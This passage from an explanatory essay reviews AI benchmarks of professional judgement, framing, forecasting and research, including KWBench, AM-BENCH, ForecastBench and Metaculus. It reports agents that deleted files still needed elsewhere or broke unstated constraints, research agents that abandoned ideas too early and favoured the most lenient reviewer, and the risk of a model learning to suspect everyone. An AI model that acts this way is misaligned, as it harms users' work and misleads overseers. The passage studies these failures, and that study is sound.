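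The expert reading is also open to dispute. Maloo writes in the notes that the aim is to make the engineer's shortcomings legally undeniable, not to fix him. Another manager might think that the company owes him a real chance to improve, and that a plan written to build a case against him is dishonest. Maloo replies that people can agree that the predicted failures are real without agreeing on the ideal plan. That is fair for the goals about code reviews. But a model's answer based on the plan's stated purpose may have differed from the expert's partly over what the company's goal should be, not only over the facts.

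### How far to trust the KWBench figures

A model fails a task if it misses any one of the five core criteria, so its answers can be fairly good even if its pass rate is low. A model that meets each criterion 77% of the time, with independent misses, would pass about 27% of tasks (0.77⁵), close to Claude Opus 4.6's 27.9%. But misses may not be independent, so the pass rate alone doesn't determine how often a model meets each criterion. At that pass rate, a model that always met either all five criteria or none would meet each one 27.9% of the time. If it missed exactly one criterion on every failed task, its average success per criterion would be about 86%.

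Maloo did not test any people. If experienced professionals met each criterion 90% of the time, again independently, they would pass only 59% of the tasks. He consulted practitioners to check that the scenarios were realistic and suitably difficult, but a full set of their own answers would show how much of the gap is due to the models and how much to the strictness of the test. Maloo is the sole author, works at an AI company, and made the final choice of criteria.

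The grader, Gemini 3 Flash, was one of the models tested, and it passed only 13.5% of the tasks. This weakness may matter less in grading, where it answers one narrow question at a time, but small errors add up. A grader that wrongly rejected 3% of satisfied criteria would fail about 14% of perfect answers. In *Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models*, Zhou and Shbita (2026) found that scores on one test of complex instructions varied by up to 2% when the same model regraded the same answers. Maloo ran each model three times and reported its best run, although the runs usually differed by only one to three percentage points.

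Maloo's breakdown by type of task is probably right that the models did worst where another party had something to hide, but its individual percentages are unreliable. He gives a pass rate of 64% for the 33 tasks that call for a hard decision, and of 50% or more in each category of the 105 tasks that mainly test professional skill. Those rates imply at least 73 passes, but Claude Opus 4.6, the best model, passed only 61 tasks in all. The rates must therefore count a task as passed if any of the top eight models passed it, which fits the total of 113 tasks that at least one of the eight solved. Even then, one pair of figures is inconsistent. On tasks where an adviser's interests conflict with the client's, Maloo puts Claude Opus 4.6 alone at 50% and all eight models together at 39%, though the combined rate can't be lower than the rate for one of the eight.

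Between them, the two best models passed 82 different tasks, but only 26 of those were passed by both. Maloo takes this to mean that each model is good at recognising different kinds of problem. Chance could explain part of the difference, since a model that passes a given task half the time would often pass it in one run and fail it in another. Maloo does not report how much the results of two runs of the same model overlap.

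### Why the models chose the wrong reading

Maloo says the models can explain the relevant ideas correctly when asked, and concludes that they have the knowledge but don't apply it. He did not run the same tasks with a hint, such as "consider what the other side wants", which would have tested this. If the hint raised the scores a great deal, the models would mainly be failing to notice that the ideas apply, whereas if it made no difference, they would be failing to reason about other people's strategies. The strong models in Li and colleagues' experiment did improve when given guidance for each type of problem, which makes a failure to notice more likely, but those were different models and problems.

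Maloo thinks models assume by default that everyone is cooperating. In one task, a company pays its developers for finding bugs, and the number found rises by 316%. For two-thirds of the bugs, the developer who found the bug had also written the faulty code. Every model praised the result, and none suggested that the company was paying people to create bugs. Maloo's explanations are that most professional writing is cooperative in tone, that people who rate answers may prefer agreeable ones, and that models learn to do what they are asked without questioning it.

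If he is right, the models recognised the wrong pattern. They had been trained on many performance plans meant to help the employee, and they wrote another one. Someone who thinks recognition is enough could accept this result and recommend training them on more plans that ended in court. Johnson and colleagues would say the models lacked the habit of checking whether this case differs from the usual one. KWBench does not settle which explanation is right.

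GPT-5.4 passed 12.8% of the tasks at its highest reasoning setting and 21.1% at the ordinary one, which is some evidence against the idea that a model will find the right frame if it reasons for longer. But this is only one model, and its answers on the tasks it passed were also worse at the higher setting, so something other than framing may have gone wrong.

Because every task contains a trap, KWBench cannot measure how often a model would see a trap that isn't there. In one task, a job candidate claims to have a rival offer of $210,000, and the correct response is to doubt her, though some candidates do have such offers. A model trained to do well on these tasks might learn to suspect everybody, which would make it a poor adviser to a planner who needs the trust of village nurses.

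### Requests that leave something out

In KWBench, the file contains the facts and the model has to recognize what they mean. Other tests remove something the solver needs, so the right response may be to ask for it or to say that the question has no answer.

*AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on seven versions of 48 computer tasks, such as setting the access permissions on a directory. One version of each task has complete instructions, and in the other six the goal, the context or the constraints are ambiguous or missing. For example, the complete version of a file task asks for a precise count of lines, the ambiguous one asks for a suitable summary, and the one without a goal names the file but not what to do with it. Five models attempted every version three times with each of four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs. To succeed, an agent had to finish the intended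 task without breaking any of its rules. With complete instructions, agents succeeded in 76.5% of runs.

| What the instructions lacked | Success if ambiguous | Success if missing |
|---|---|---|
| The goal | 25.0% | 12.5% |
| The context, such as which data source to use | 27.8% | 19.4% |
| The constraints, such as what the agent may not open | 33.7% | 0.0% |

The zero is partly unavoidable, because the researchers still enforced the rules they had removed from the instructions. Agents finished the work in 77.5% of those runs, but broke an unstated rule every time they finished. A careful person might guess to leave protected files alone, but could not guess every restriction. The low figure for missing goals is also partly unavoidable, since nobody can reliably produce a line count when the request does not mention one.

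*Ignorance or Incompetence?*, a study of how to build such tasks, tested an agent on 15 tasks with and without the relevant document. The agent passed 68.0% of runs with the document and none without it. Because it had the skill for most of the tasks, its failures without the document are weak evidence about its reasoning.

How often an agent asks questions is therefore a better guide to whether it noticed the gap. Agents using one of the four harnesses asked a question in 26.6% of the runs with incomplete instructions, compared with only about 9 to 11% for agents using the other three. Nobody answered the questions, so Huang and colleagues estimated how much answers would have helped. For every run in which an agent asked a question, they substituted that agent's average result on the complete version of the task. This raised success from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only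 from 0.0% to 3.2% when the constraints were missing, which the agents rarely asked about.

The difference between harnesses suggests that how often a model asks depends a good deal on the surrounding software, and so a low rate of asking is not a fixed property of the model. A ministry that wants its system to ask more often could change the harness, which is much easier than training a new model.

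In Huang and colleagues' results, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest success rates of the five models when the instructions were complete. Averaged over the six incomplete versions, they came fourth and fifth, at 17.0% and 13.6%, while DeepSeek V4 Flash came first at 24.8%. DeepSeek V4 Pro was last with complete instructions but first when the goal was missing. Five models are too few to establish a general rule, but in this group success with complete instructions was a poor predictor of success with incomplete ones.

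Mathematics offers a clearer case, because a question that lacks a necessary premise has no correct answer. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) have models write mathematics questions for one another. A model may object that a question is ill-posed if it can point to the flaw, such as an undefined term or two readings with different answers, and the researchers discard the question if judges uphold the objection. This is a sensible way to keep bad questions out of a test, but it doesn't test whether models notice flaws unprompted, because they are told that they may object. Testing that would require mixing a defective question with sound ones without warning, much as Richardson and colleagues proposed.

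### Needs that the user did not mention

The solver can often find missing information by looking for it instead of asking. Labelbox's *Implicit intelligence* puts agents in a simulated iPhone and gives them 205 requests that leave out something important. In one, a user asks the agent to delete old interview recordings to free up space. Four recordings are past the 90-day limit for keeping them, but two of those are attached to unfinished tasks in another app. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 Pro deleted all four. Gemini 3 Flash, a cheaper model, checked the other app and deleted only the other two. The agent cannot read everything on the phone before each action, so it has to choose what to check, which is a small version of the frame problem.

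An agent passes a scenario only if it meets every one of two to seven criteria. Claude Opus 4.6, which also framed professional problems best, was the best at inferring what a phone user wanted, passing 53.2% of the scenarios. Labelbox reports that extra reasoning helped some models and hurt others. GPT-5.4 passed 27.3% at its ordinary setting and 25.9% at its highest, a difference well within the margin of error.

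Later models did not always do better. At their ordinary settings, GPT-5 passed 44.9%, GPT-5.2 33.7% and GPT-5.4 27.3%, with margins of error of about six or seven points. Claude Opus 4.7 also scored lower than Claude Opus 4.6, though that difference could be due to chance. The later models took fewer steps, with GPT-5.4 averaging 4.0 per scenario against 5.6 for GPT-5. They may have learned to finish quickly, which would save users time on most requests but occasionally cause them to lose a file. Taking more steps is not enough by itself, since Gemma 3n E4B, the weakest model tested, averaged 5.1 steps and passed 4.9%.

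Labelbox sells data and evaluation services to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in showing that models have gaps, but no obvious reason to make GPT-5.4 look worse than GPT-5. The decline is probably the clearest sign that framing does not automatically improve with each new model.

### Restating a problem that somebody has posed

Framing includes choosing how to represent a problem once it has been identified. In *Same Task, Different Statement*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rewrote 1,064 problems in mathematics, logic and programming without changing their meaning or correct answers. Some rewrites split a problem into smaller goals, some removed distracting detail, and others recast the problem as a different kind of task, for example by turning a command into a question about the desired result. Eight models then attempted every version.

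On average, the models solved 56.0% of the original problems. That rose to 83.6% when the researchers counted a problem as solved if the original or any of its rewrites led to the right answer. Some of that gain is luck from having more attempts, but the wording also mattered. Six attempts at the original wording raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 43.7% to 54.8%. The original plus five free paraphrases reached 60.3%, and the original plus a fixed set of the structured rewrites reached 76.0%.

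The best rewrite depended on the type of problem. On classification problems, splitting the problem into goals raised accuracy by 16.7 percentage points, while recasting it as another kind of task lowered accuracy by 23.6 points. Zhang and colleagues then tested whether GPT-4o could choose rewrites for itself on new problems. When it chose from the text alone, accuracy fell by 5.6 points on the problems it rewrote. When it also had a table of which rewrite had worked for each type, accuracy on the problems it rewrote rose by 11.0 points. It rewrote about a fifth of the problems in each case, so the table raised accuracy over the whole set only from 61.7% to 63.8%.

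This supports the recognition view on a small scale, because choosing a representation with the table was mostly pattern recognition. But the researchers could make the table only because they had tried every rewrite on problems with known answers, and nobody can do that for vaccination campaigns. GPT-4o, which chose the representations, is also old, and a current model might choose better without help. GPT-5-mini, one of the stronger solvers in the study, gained almost nothing from the table.

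Sensitivity to wording is a problem for the other tests too. Zhou and Shbita cite an earlier finding that scores on a popular test of instruction-following fell by up to 61.8% when researchers reworded the prompts. A model that fails one of Maloo's tasks might pass it if the same facts came in a different order, so one version of each scenario gives only a rough measure of what a model can recognise. This does not excuse the models, since people who frame a problem badly sometimes do better after hearing it retold.

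### Newer models on client work

Surge AI's *DAYJOB* is a test that partly involves framing. In its law section, agents review contracts, investigate companies before a purchase and support litigation. The instructions don't tell the agent exactly what to do, so it has to work out what the client needs before it produces the document. GPT-6 Astra, which did so well on ARC-AGI-3, scored 36.6%, and a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 41.4%. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 23.7%.

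The contrast with 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 is suggestive, but the legal test gives a single score for both working out what the client needs and doing the legal work. An agent that understood the client but misread a statute would also lose marks. Claude Opus 5.5 ranked first with 52.3% on another Surge AI test, in which agents follow a written company policy. It may do better when somebody has written down what matters, or the legal documents may be harder. Surge AI, like Labelbox, sells data to AI developers.

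Tests that require a system to meet every criterion can make it look worse than it is. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes AA-Briefcase, in which models work on projects that would last several weeks and must piece together the facts from thousands of messages, emails and meeting transcripts. The best model, Claude Fable 5, met all the criteria on only 3% of tasks. On hypothetical tasks with 20 criteria each, a model that met each criterion 85% of the time would meet them all on about 4% of tasks. It is more telling that no model met even half the criteria on 31 of the 91 tasks.

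The same model did very well when experts had stated the problem for it. Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on Tier 4, the hardest part of the FrontierMath set of research-level mathematics problems, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. This makes it unlikely that the model lacks reasoning ability. But AA-Briefcase also tests memory, patience and attention to detail over a long project, so framing cannot explain the whole difference between 88% and 3%.

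### How quickly low scores have risen

Low scores on new tests have rarely lasted. Marro and colleagues note that language models took about three years to pass 90% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. A model first scored almost perfectly on MATH, a set of competition problems from 2021, in December 2024. Scores on later tests rose faster. The best score on FrontierMath's Tier 4 was about 5% when it appeared in July 2025. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that by September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version, and that Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the test, had declared the tier saturated. On ARC-AGI-3, the best score under standard conditions rose from 0.50% to 62.7% in less than six months.

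The 27.9% score on KWBench may therefore not be a lasting limit. The test may even be easy to train for, because its criteria are yes-or-no questions that another model can grade, and developers could use similar ones as a reward. Maloo has also published the tasks with his notes on what an expert would see in them, so a model trained on those notes could recite the answers.

There are reasons to expect slower progress on framing in general. A proof is right or wrong whoever checks it, but the answer key for the engineer's plan depends on a view of what the company should aim for, which people could dispute. Developers need experienced people to write more training examples of this kind, and those people will sometimes disagree. Successive GPT models also scored lower on Labelbox's scenarios, which shows that progress in one area can come with losses in another.

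If KWBench scores rise sharply, researchers will have to find out what the models have learned. An official who has seen a hundred plans end in court has gained real knowledge, and a model could learn in the same way. To distinguish such knowledge from blanket suspicion, a new test would need scenarios that look like Maloo's but contain no trap, in which the candidate really has another offer and the engineer really wants to improve.

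## Whether AI systems judge well under uncertainty

Someone who has found the right problem still has to judge how things will turn out, often with little evidence. Researchers can score this part of judgement when a question will eventually have a definite answer, by collecting probabilities in advance and comparing them with what happened.

### How to score a forecast

The usual measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For a yes-or-no question, it is the squared difference between the forecaster's probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The overall score is the average over many questions, and lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

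Suppose a forecaster says 80% on ten questions and six of the events happen. She is off by 0.2 six times and by 0.8 four times, so her average squared error is (6 × 0.04 + 4 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.28. If she had said 50% every time, it would have been lower, at 0.25.

Another meteorologist, Allan Murphy, showed in 1973 how to split the score into three parts:

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + base uncertainty

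Calculating the parts starts with grouping the forecasts by stated probability. Miscalibration is the squared gap between a group's stated probability and the share of its events that happened, averaged over all forecasts. Resolution is the squared gap between that share and b, the share for all the questions together, averaged the same way. Base uncertainty is b(1 − b), which depends only on the questions.

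The forecaster in the example gave every event the same probability, so her forecasts form a single group and her resolution is zero. Her miscalibration is (0.8 − 0.6)² = 0.04 and the base uncertainty is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, which add up to 0.28. Here is how she compares with two other forecasters on the same ten questions.

| Forecasts | Miscalibration | Resolution | Base uncertainty | Brier score |
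|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% on all ten | 0.04 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| 60% on all ten | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 80% on five, of which four happen, and 40% on five, of which two happen | 0 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.20 |

The second forecaster is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell which events are more likely than others. If the questions were about whether refrigerators would fail, the vaccination planner could use the second forecaster's answers to estimate how many would fail, but only the third forecaster's answers would help the planner decide which to replace. The main AI forecasting contests rank entrants by overall accuracy, so an entrant could rank higher because of better calibration, better resolution or both.

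### How AI systems caught up on ForecastBench

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. As Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger explain in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, it issues 500 questions every two weeks. Half are "dataset" questions, which a program generates from sources such as economic statistics and Wikipedia. One asked whether the number of riots in the Philippines would exceed its recent average. The other half are "market" questions from prediction platforms, where people bet or give probabilities. One asked whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030.

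All the questions are about the future, so the answers cannot be in a model's training data. This is a better safeguard than testing a model on past events, which its training data may cover. New systems appear on the main leaderboard only after 50 days, because early results are unreliable.

In autumn 2025 the best model, GPT-4.5, had a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.101, worse than the superforecasters' 0.081. Bastani and colleagues extrapolated the trend and expected models to catch up in November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. In July 2026, four months earlier than expected, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. AI systems had matched the superforecasters on dataset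 questions in May, and by July a system from Cassi AI also ranked above them on market questions, which more often concern one-off events.

"Indistinguishable" means the data do not rule out equal accuracy. For Cassi's system the p-value was 0.41, so a gap of that size could easily arise by chance between two equally good forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute last collected superforecasters' forecasts in 2024, so it has to extrapolate to compare them with systems that answered later questions. It planned a new round for autumn 2026.

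Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, has a commercial reason to dispute the result. Its *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters in 2024 worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams and revise often. The objection is reasonable, because experiments have linked both habits to greater accuracy, so the AI systems have matched superforecasters working under a handicap. But the AI systems were improving fast relative to the superforecasters. In April, according to the company's own earlier post, *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, superforecasters led the nearest AI entrant on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8 on a 100-point scale where higher is better, but by August they trailed by a point.

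### How much of the skill belongs to the crowd

Many of the systems were given the current market price, which is in effect other people's forecast. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its prompt, and that it submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions. Copying the price is sensible, since markets are fairly accurate, but it takes little judgement.

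*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of 423,396 forecasts with published code, calculates that submitting the price given in the prompt would score 70.9 on the 100-point scale. The institute's own baseline models scored about 51.5 without the price, barely above the 50 for always answering 50%. With the price they scored 68.1, still less than they would have scored by copying it. Three-quarters of the leaderboard entries scored no higher than copying the price would.

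Dominus also found that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the market, and that none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. This comparison is a little harsh because it uses the market price on the day forecasts were due, which was about ten days more recent than the price in the prompt. Some of the 442 may therefore have improved on the information they received.

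Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market. Other people had already singled out both, so Dominus could fairly test them without the correction, and both passed. The superforecasters had also seen the prices, and one wrote that the market's 36% seemed about right. Copying the market therefore explains why many mediocre systems look respectable, but not why the best one matched the superforecasters. Cassi's system and the superforecasters both seem to have added something to the crowd's estimate.

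In a *Financial Times* test on the US central bank's interest-rate decisions, an AI system relied heavily on market data and only matched the market. Good Judgment cites the test and thinks that the AI has nothing to add when the market is wrong. Before the September 2025 meeting, market prices implied a chance of a cut in the low 90s, the AI's forecast dipped below 90%, and superforecasters stayed at 100%. The bank did cut rates, but one correct forecast proves very little. On that question, a forecast of 100% has a Brier score of 0 and a forecast of 92% has a score of 0.0064, where lower is better. Good Judgment also says that its forecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions, which would be better evidence if someone independent confirmed it.

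### Bots against professionals at Metaculus

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs a more recent comparison in which a team of ten professional forecasters (Pros) and the ten best bots answer the same questions. In spring 2026 there were 99 questions, including yes-or-no questions, multiple-choice questions and estimates of quantities such as the price of petrol. Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts from the bots. The Pros had three days for each question, while the bots had an hour and a half. The Pros could also discuss the questions with each other, so Good Judgment's complaint about isolated experts doesn't apply here.

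For a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 × ln(bots' probability / Pros' probability), where both probabilities are for what actually happened. Zero means a tie, and a negative score means the Pros did better. The results come from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026).

| Season | Bot team's average score | Pros significantly ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
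| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

On a yes-or-no question, a score of −20.03 corresponds to the bots giving the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the Pros did, such as 49% instead of 60%. A score of −0.26 corresponds to a difference of about 0.3%. The improvement between mid-2025 and spring 2026 is far too large to be luck, but the small change since then could be due to chance.

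The best individual forecasters were still people. When Wilson ranked everyone separately, Pros took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in the spring. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so combining forecasts helps only when most of them are good.

On 5 September 2026 a bot also won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting tournament open to people, with hundreds of entrants. Other AI systems came second and fifth. The questions included how much Brent crude would cost and whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread beyond a cruise ship's passengers. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, the bot's developer, Jeffrey Liang, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it, and beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

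The human entrants were not necessarily the world's best, and the cup covers only about four months. It also awards the most points to whoever stays closest to the right answer for longest. People who update their forecasts often tend to be more accurate, and a bot can check the news at any hour. Some of the winner's advantage may come from updating more often, which is useful to a planner too but isn't what people usually mean by good judgement.

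### What the forecaster does not have to decide

In all these contests, as in the Good Judgment Project, someone other than the forecaster framed the questions, including the possible answers and the deadline. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* shows how much work that can be. The blogger wanted to know whether a project to end colds and similar infections would succeed. Forecasters need a more exact question, so he asked a system from the company FutureSearch whether the rate of colds would halve by 2040. The system sent out three subordinate agents, read 16 websites, and answered 7% after five minutes.

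Its reasons were sensible. The project would have to overcome more than 200 viruses, get through trials and persuade people to use the product for a mild illness. The system also pointed out that the United States does not routinely count colds, so it might be impossible to tell whether the rate had halved, and it suggested a softer target of a 25% reduction. This was a modest criticism of how he had framed the question, but the new target was only a variation on it. The system did not, at least in that answer, ask what he would do differently if he knew the odds.

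Forecasting companies say their systems have also begun to write questions. Toby Shevlane, a founder of Mantic, makes this claim in The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. Any language model can list questions about a vaccination campaign, so the useful test would be whether the list includes the question that would change the plan.

A decision-maker usually wants to know what will happen if she does something. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year before the post appeared. The institute's researchers expected gradual improvement and thought the systems were still behind the best people.

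Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead. Suppose the planner asks what share of children a district will reach if it chooses vaccines that need no refrigeration. Districts that choose them may be the ones with power cuts, bad roads and few nurses, so a low forecast could be accurate even if the choice itself helps. To find the effect of the choice, a system has to hold everything else constant, and in real life nobody can observe the same district under both plans. The institute's researchers are using Freeciv, a strategy game, because they can reload a saved game, change one decision and compare the outcomes.

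Long-range forecasts are hard to test because the results can take decades to arrive. A forecaster at Mantic told the Hindustan Times that human judgement still has an edge over periods of years, but competent AI forecasters have not existed long enough for anyone to check this claim.

Good judgment also requires acting well on a good probability. Stair AI (2026), a company that sells software for auditing AI agents, had 56 agents bet on World Cup matches and record their reasoning. In a press release, it says that agents bet against the outcome their reasoning most favoured 24% of the time. It treats this as a mistake, but such bets are often sensible. If an agent thinks a team has a 60% chance of winning and the market price implies 75%, a bet against the team costs 25 cents and has a 40% chance of paying a dollar, for an average profit of 15 cents. More worryingly, the company calculates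 that 68% of the agents would have ended up with more money, using the same forecasts, if they had sized their bets to match their stated probabilities. The source is weak, but forecasting tournaments do not test how well agents act on their forecasts at all.

### Revising a diagnosis on ambiguous evidence

Doctors often have to act before anyone can know the right answer, and medical schools use script concordance tests to assess how they weigh evidence in such cases. The test-taker reads about a patient and a possible diagnosis, then rates how a new fact changes the likelihood of that diagnosis, from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely). For example, the possible diagnosis might be measles in a child with a fever and a rash, and the new fact might be that the child has had both doses of the vaccine.

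A panel of experienced doctors rates the same fact, and more than one rating can earn credit. An answer's score is the number of panel members who chose it divided by the number who chose the most common answer. For example, if nine members of a hypothetical 15-doctor panel choose −1, five choose −2 and one chooses 0, then −1 earns a full point, −2 earns 0.56 (5/9) and 0 earns 0.11. The test scores the revision rather than the final diagnosis, so a test-taker needs to know how often vaccinated children get measles, as well as knowing the disease itself.

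*Assessment of Large Language Models in Clinical Reasoning* (McCoy et al., 2025) compared language models with medical students and doctors on tests of this kind. The models did about as well as the students but worse than senior trainees and fully qualified doctors. They tended to be overconfident, choosing extreme ratings too readily. Newer models have since overtaken these. If newer models show the same pattern, it would be a specific failure of judgement, because they would recognise that a fact matters but misjudge how much, despite having far more medical knowledge than any student.

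When panel members mostly choose moderate ratings, someone who never picks an extreme can gain marks without knowing any medicine, and a model could learn to do that. The scoring is also based on agreement with experts, without checking what happened to the patient. If the panel shares a mistaken belief about vaccinated children, anyone with the same belief gains marks. A Brier score does not have this problem, but it can be calculated only when the outcome is known.

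### Knowing when not to answer

Sometimes the evidence supports no answer. Whether a system says so depends partly on how developers mark its answers in training. If a right answer earns one point and everything else earns nothing, a guess with a 5% chance of being right is better than "I don't know". Suppose instead that a wrong answer costs c points. Answering then pays on average only if p, the chance of being right, satisfies

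p − c(1 − p) > 0, or p > c / (1 + c)

With c = 1, the system should answer when it is more than 50% sure, and with c = 9, when it is more than 90% sure. Somebody has to choose c, much as the bank had to decide how bad a false alarm was. A planner would want a low c when asking for a list of possible problems and a high one when asking whether a batch of vaccine is safe.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko et al., 2025) tested models on questions that nobody could properly answer, for example because they lacked essential information or rested on a false premise. Models with extra training in reasoning declined to answer less often than comparable models without it, even in mathematics and science. This counts against the claim that judgement comes with better reasoning, though it may reflect training that did not reward declining. If so, developers could correct it by changing what they reward.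 The study tested models from 2025, and the result may not hold for current ones.

### Choosing without odds

In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg published what is now a classic economics test of how people choose when the odds are unknown. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, which suggests they think red is more likely. But most would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which suggests they think black is more likely, since yellow appears in both bets. No set of probabilities fits both choices, so anyone who makes both breaks Savage's axioms.

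Most people offered bets on Ellsberg's urn avoid the ones whose odds they do not know, and theorists still disagree about whether this is a mistake. A model's choices on the urn therefore cannot show whether it has good judgement. The model may also have learned to avoid those bets from people, or to follow the axioms of expected utility from textbooks that discuss this very urn. Researchers can learn more by testing whether a model makes the same choice when the problem is about clinics or shipments instead of balls, because a preference that changes with the wording is hard to defend on any theory.

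Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found this sort of inconsistency in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. In moral dilemmas, the models they tested favoured doing nothing more strongly than people did. Most also tended to answer "no", so their advice could flip when the researchers reworded a question so that "no" meant acting. The researchers traced both biases mainly to the extra training that turns a language model into a chatbot, rather than to the human writing it learned from. A planner could check for this inconsistency by asking each question in both forms.

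### Recognition, search and aggregation

The best case that recognition and reasoning are enough comes from forecasting. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for current information, discards what is old or irrelevant, and combines the estimates of several models. This is very close to how Simon's architect worked, turning a vague task into small ones and letting each result bring something new to mind. A forecaster who works with an AI company now thinks that judgement matters less than he used to believe. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) argues that people often use judgement as a substitute for analysis that would take too long. A machine can do that analysis; one system, for example, read election results in Amharic from official Ethiopian documents and followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel plans.

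More reasoning also improves forecasts. In Metaculus's spring round, eight models entered at both an ordinary and a higher reasoning setting, and all eight did better at the higher one. On KWBench, where the model had to find the problem itself, GPT-5.4 did worse at its highest setting. The tasks were different and the KWBench result comes from only one model, but the contrast is what one would expect if reasoning helps mostly after someone has asked the question.

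People still supply some of the strategy that AI systems use to forecast. In its standard instructions, Metaculus tells its own bots to describe how each outcome could happen and to give extra weight to the status quo. Johnson and colleagues could fairly say that the designers are doing the metacognition. A defender of the systems could answer that human forecasters learn the same habits from an hour of training, and that a system rewarded for accuracy would probably learn them without being told.

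The more serious limit is the choice of questions. Tournament organisers pick events whose outcomes will be known soon and beyond dispute, and forecasters get prompt, accurate feedback on hundreds of them. Those are nearly the conditions under which Kahneman and Klein expected skill to develop, and under which Meehl's formulas had been outperforming clinicians since the 1950s. Success in these tournaments shows that expert forecasting needs no special human faculty, contrary to what some people expected. It is much weaker evidence about whether the planner will think to ask about refrigeration, or about what she should do when she has no comparable districts to count.

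According to Astral Codex Ten, both human and AI superforecasters have underestimated AI progress year after year, and in the summer of 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of open questions in mathematics, that year. One such miss would be unremarkable, since events with a 5% chance do happen. But repeated misses in the same direction suggest that the usual approach, starting from how often similar things have happened and adjusting slightly, works badly when the past is a poor guide. Some of the researchers think the errors amount to one large error, because advances in AI tend to come in clusters, and that forecasts will be about right again later.

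## Whether AI judgement holds up in research and business

Forecasters in a tournament get a question that is already framed, and they soon learn the answer. People who run a research project or a shop get less help, and have to choose what to pursue, notice when it is going badly, and decide whether to persist, change course or stop.

### Two research questions and two rejections

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents the central questions of two papers that were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers. An author of each paper, who had spent months on the same question, then graded the agents' work as a submission to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

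One question was how far people can control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to build a detector that warns when a model's incoming data has drifted from the kind it was trained on. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an open-source harness, and had six days, $3,000 of model credit, graphics processors and web access.

The agents did all the engineering, running hundreds of experiments, repairing crashed machines and fixing every technical fault except a bug in OpenClaw. Their literature reviews impressed the graders, and their first hypotheses resembled the ones the human authors had started with. But the graders gave their two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

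The main reason was that the agents gave up good ideas too early. The persona agent had planned to compare three methods over 36 to 48 hours, but it tried one, saw some positive results and stopped exploring after five hours. The detector agent tested six approaches on small or artificial data in 14 hours and rejected them all with 110 hours left. It then argued that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this "a huge leap".

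The detector agent treated weak tests as if they were strong ones, but a negative result from a weak test is a poor reason to drop an idea. Suppose a researcher thinks an idea has a 50% chance of being right, and her test reports an effect 5% of the time when there is none. If the test would detect a real effect only 30% of the time, a negative result should lower her estimate to 42%. If it would detect a real effect 90% of the time, her estimate should fall to about 10%.

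The agents were warned repeatedly that their papers were poor. A second copy of the model reviewed the drafts and never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. It raised many of the same objections as the graders. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. David Africa, who graded the persona paper, said the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one". When outside reviewing tools disagreed, both agents gave too much weight to the most lenient one.

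These agents could detect failure, at least with a reviewer's help, but they didn't respond to it well. But the reviewer may have been less reliable than it looks, because both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done equally well.

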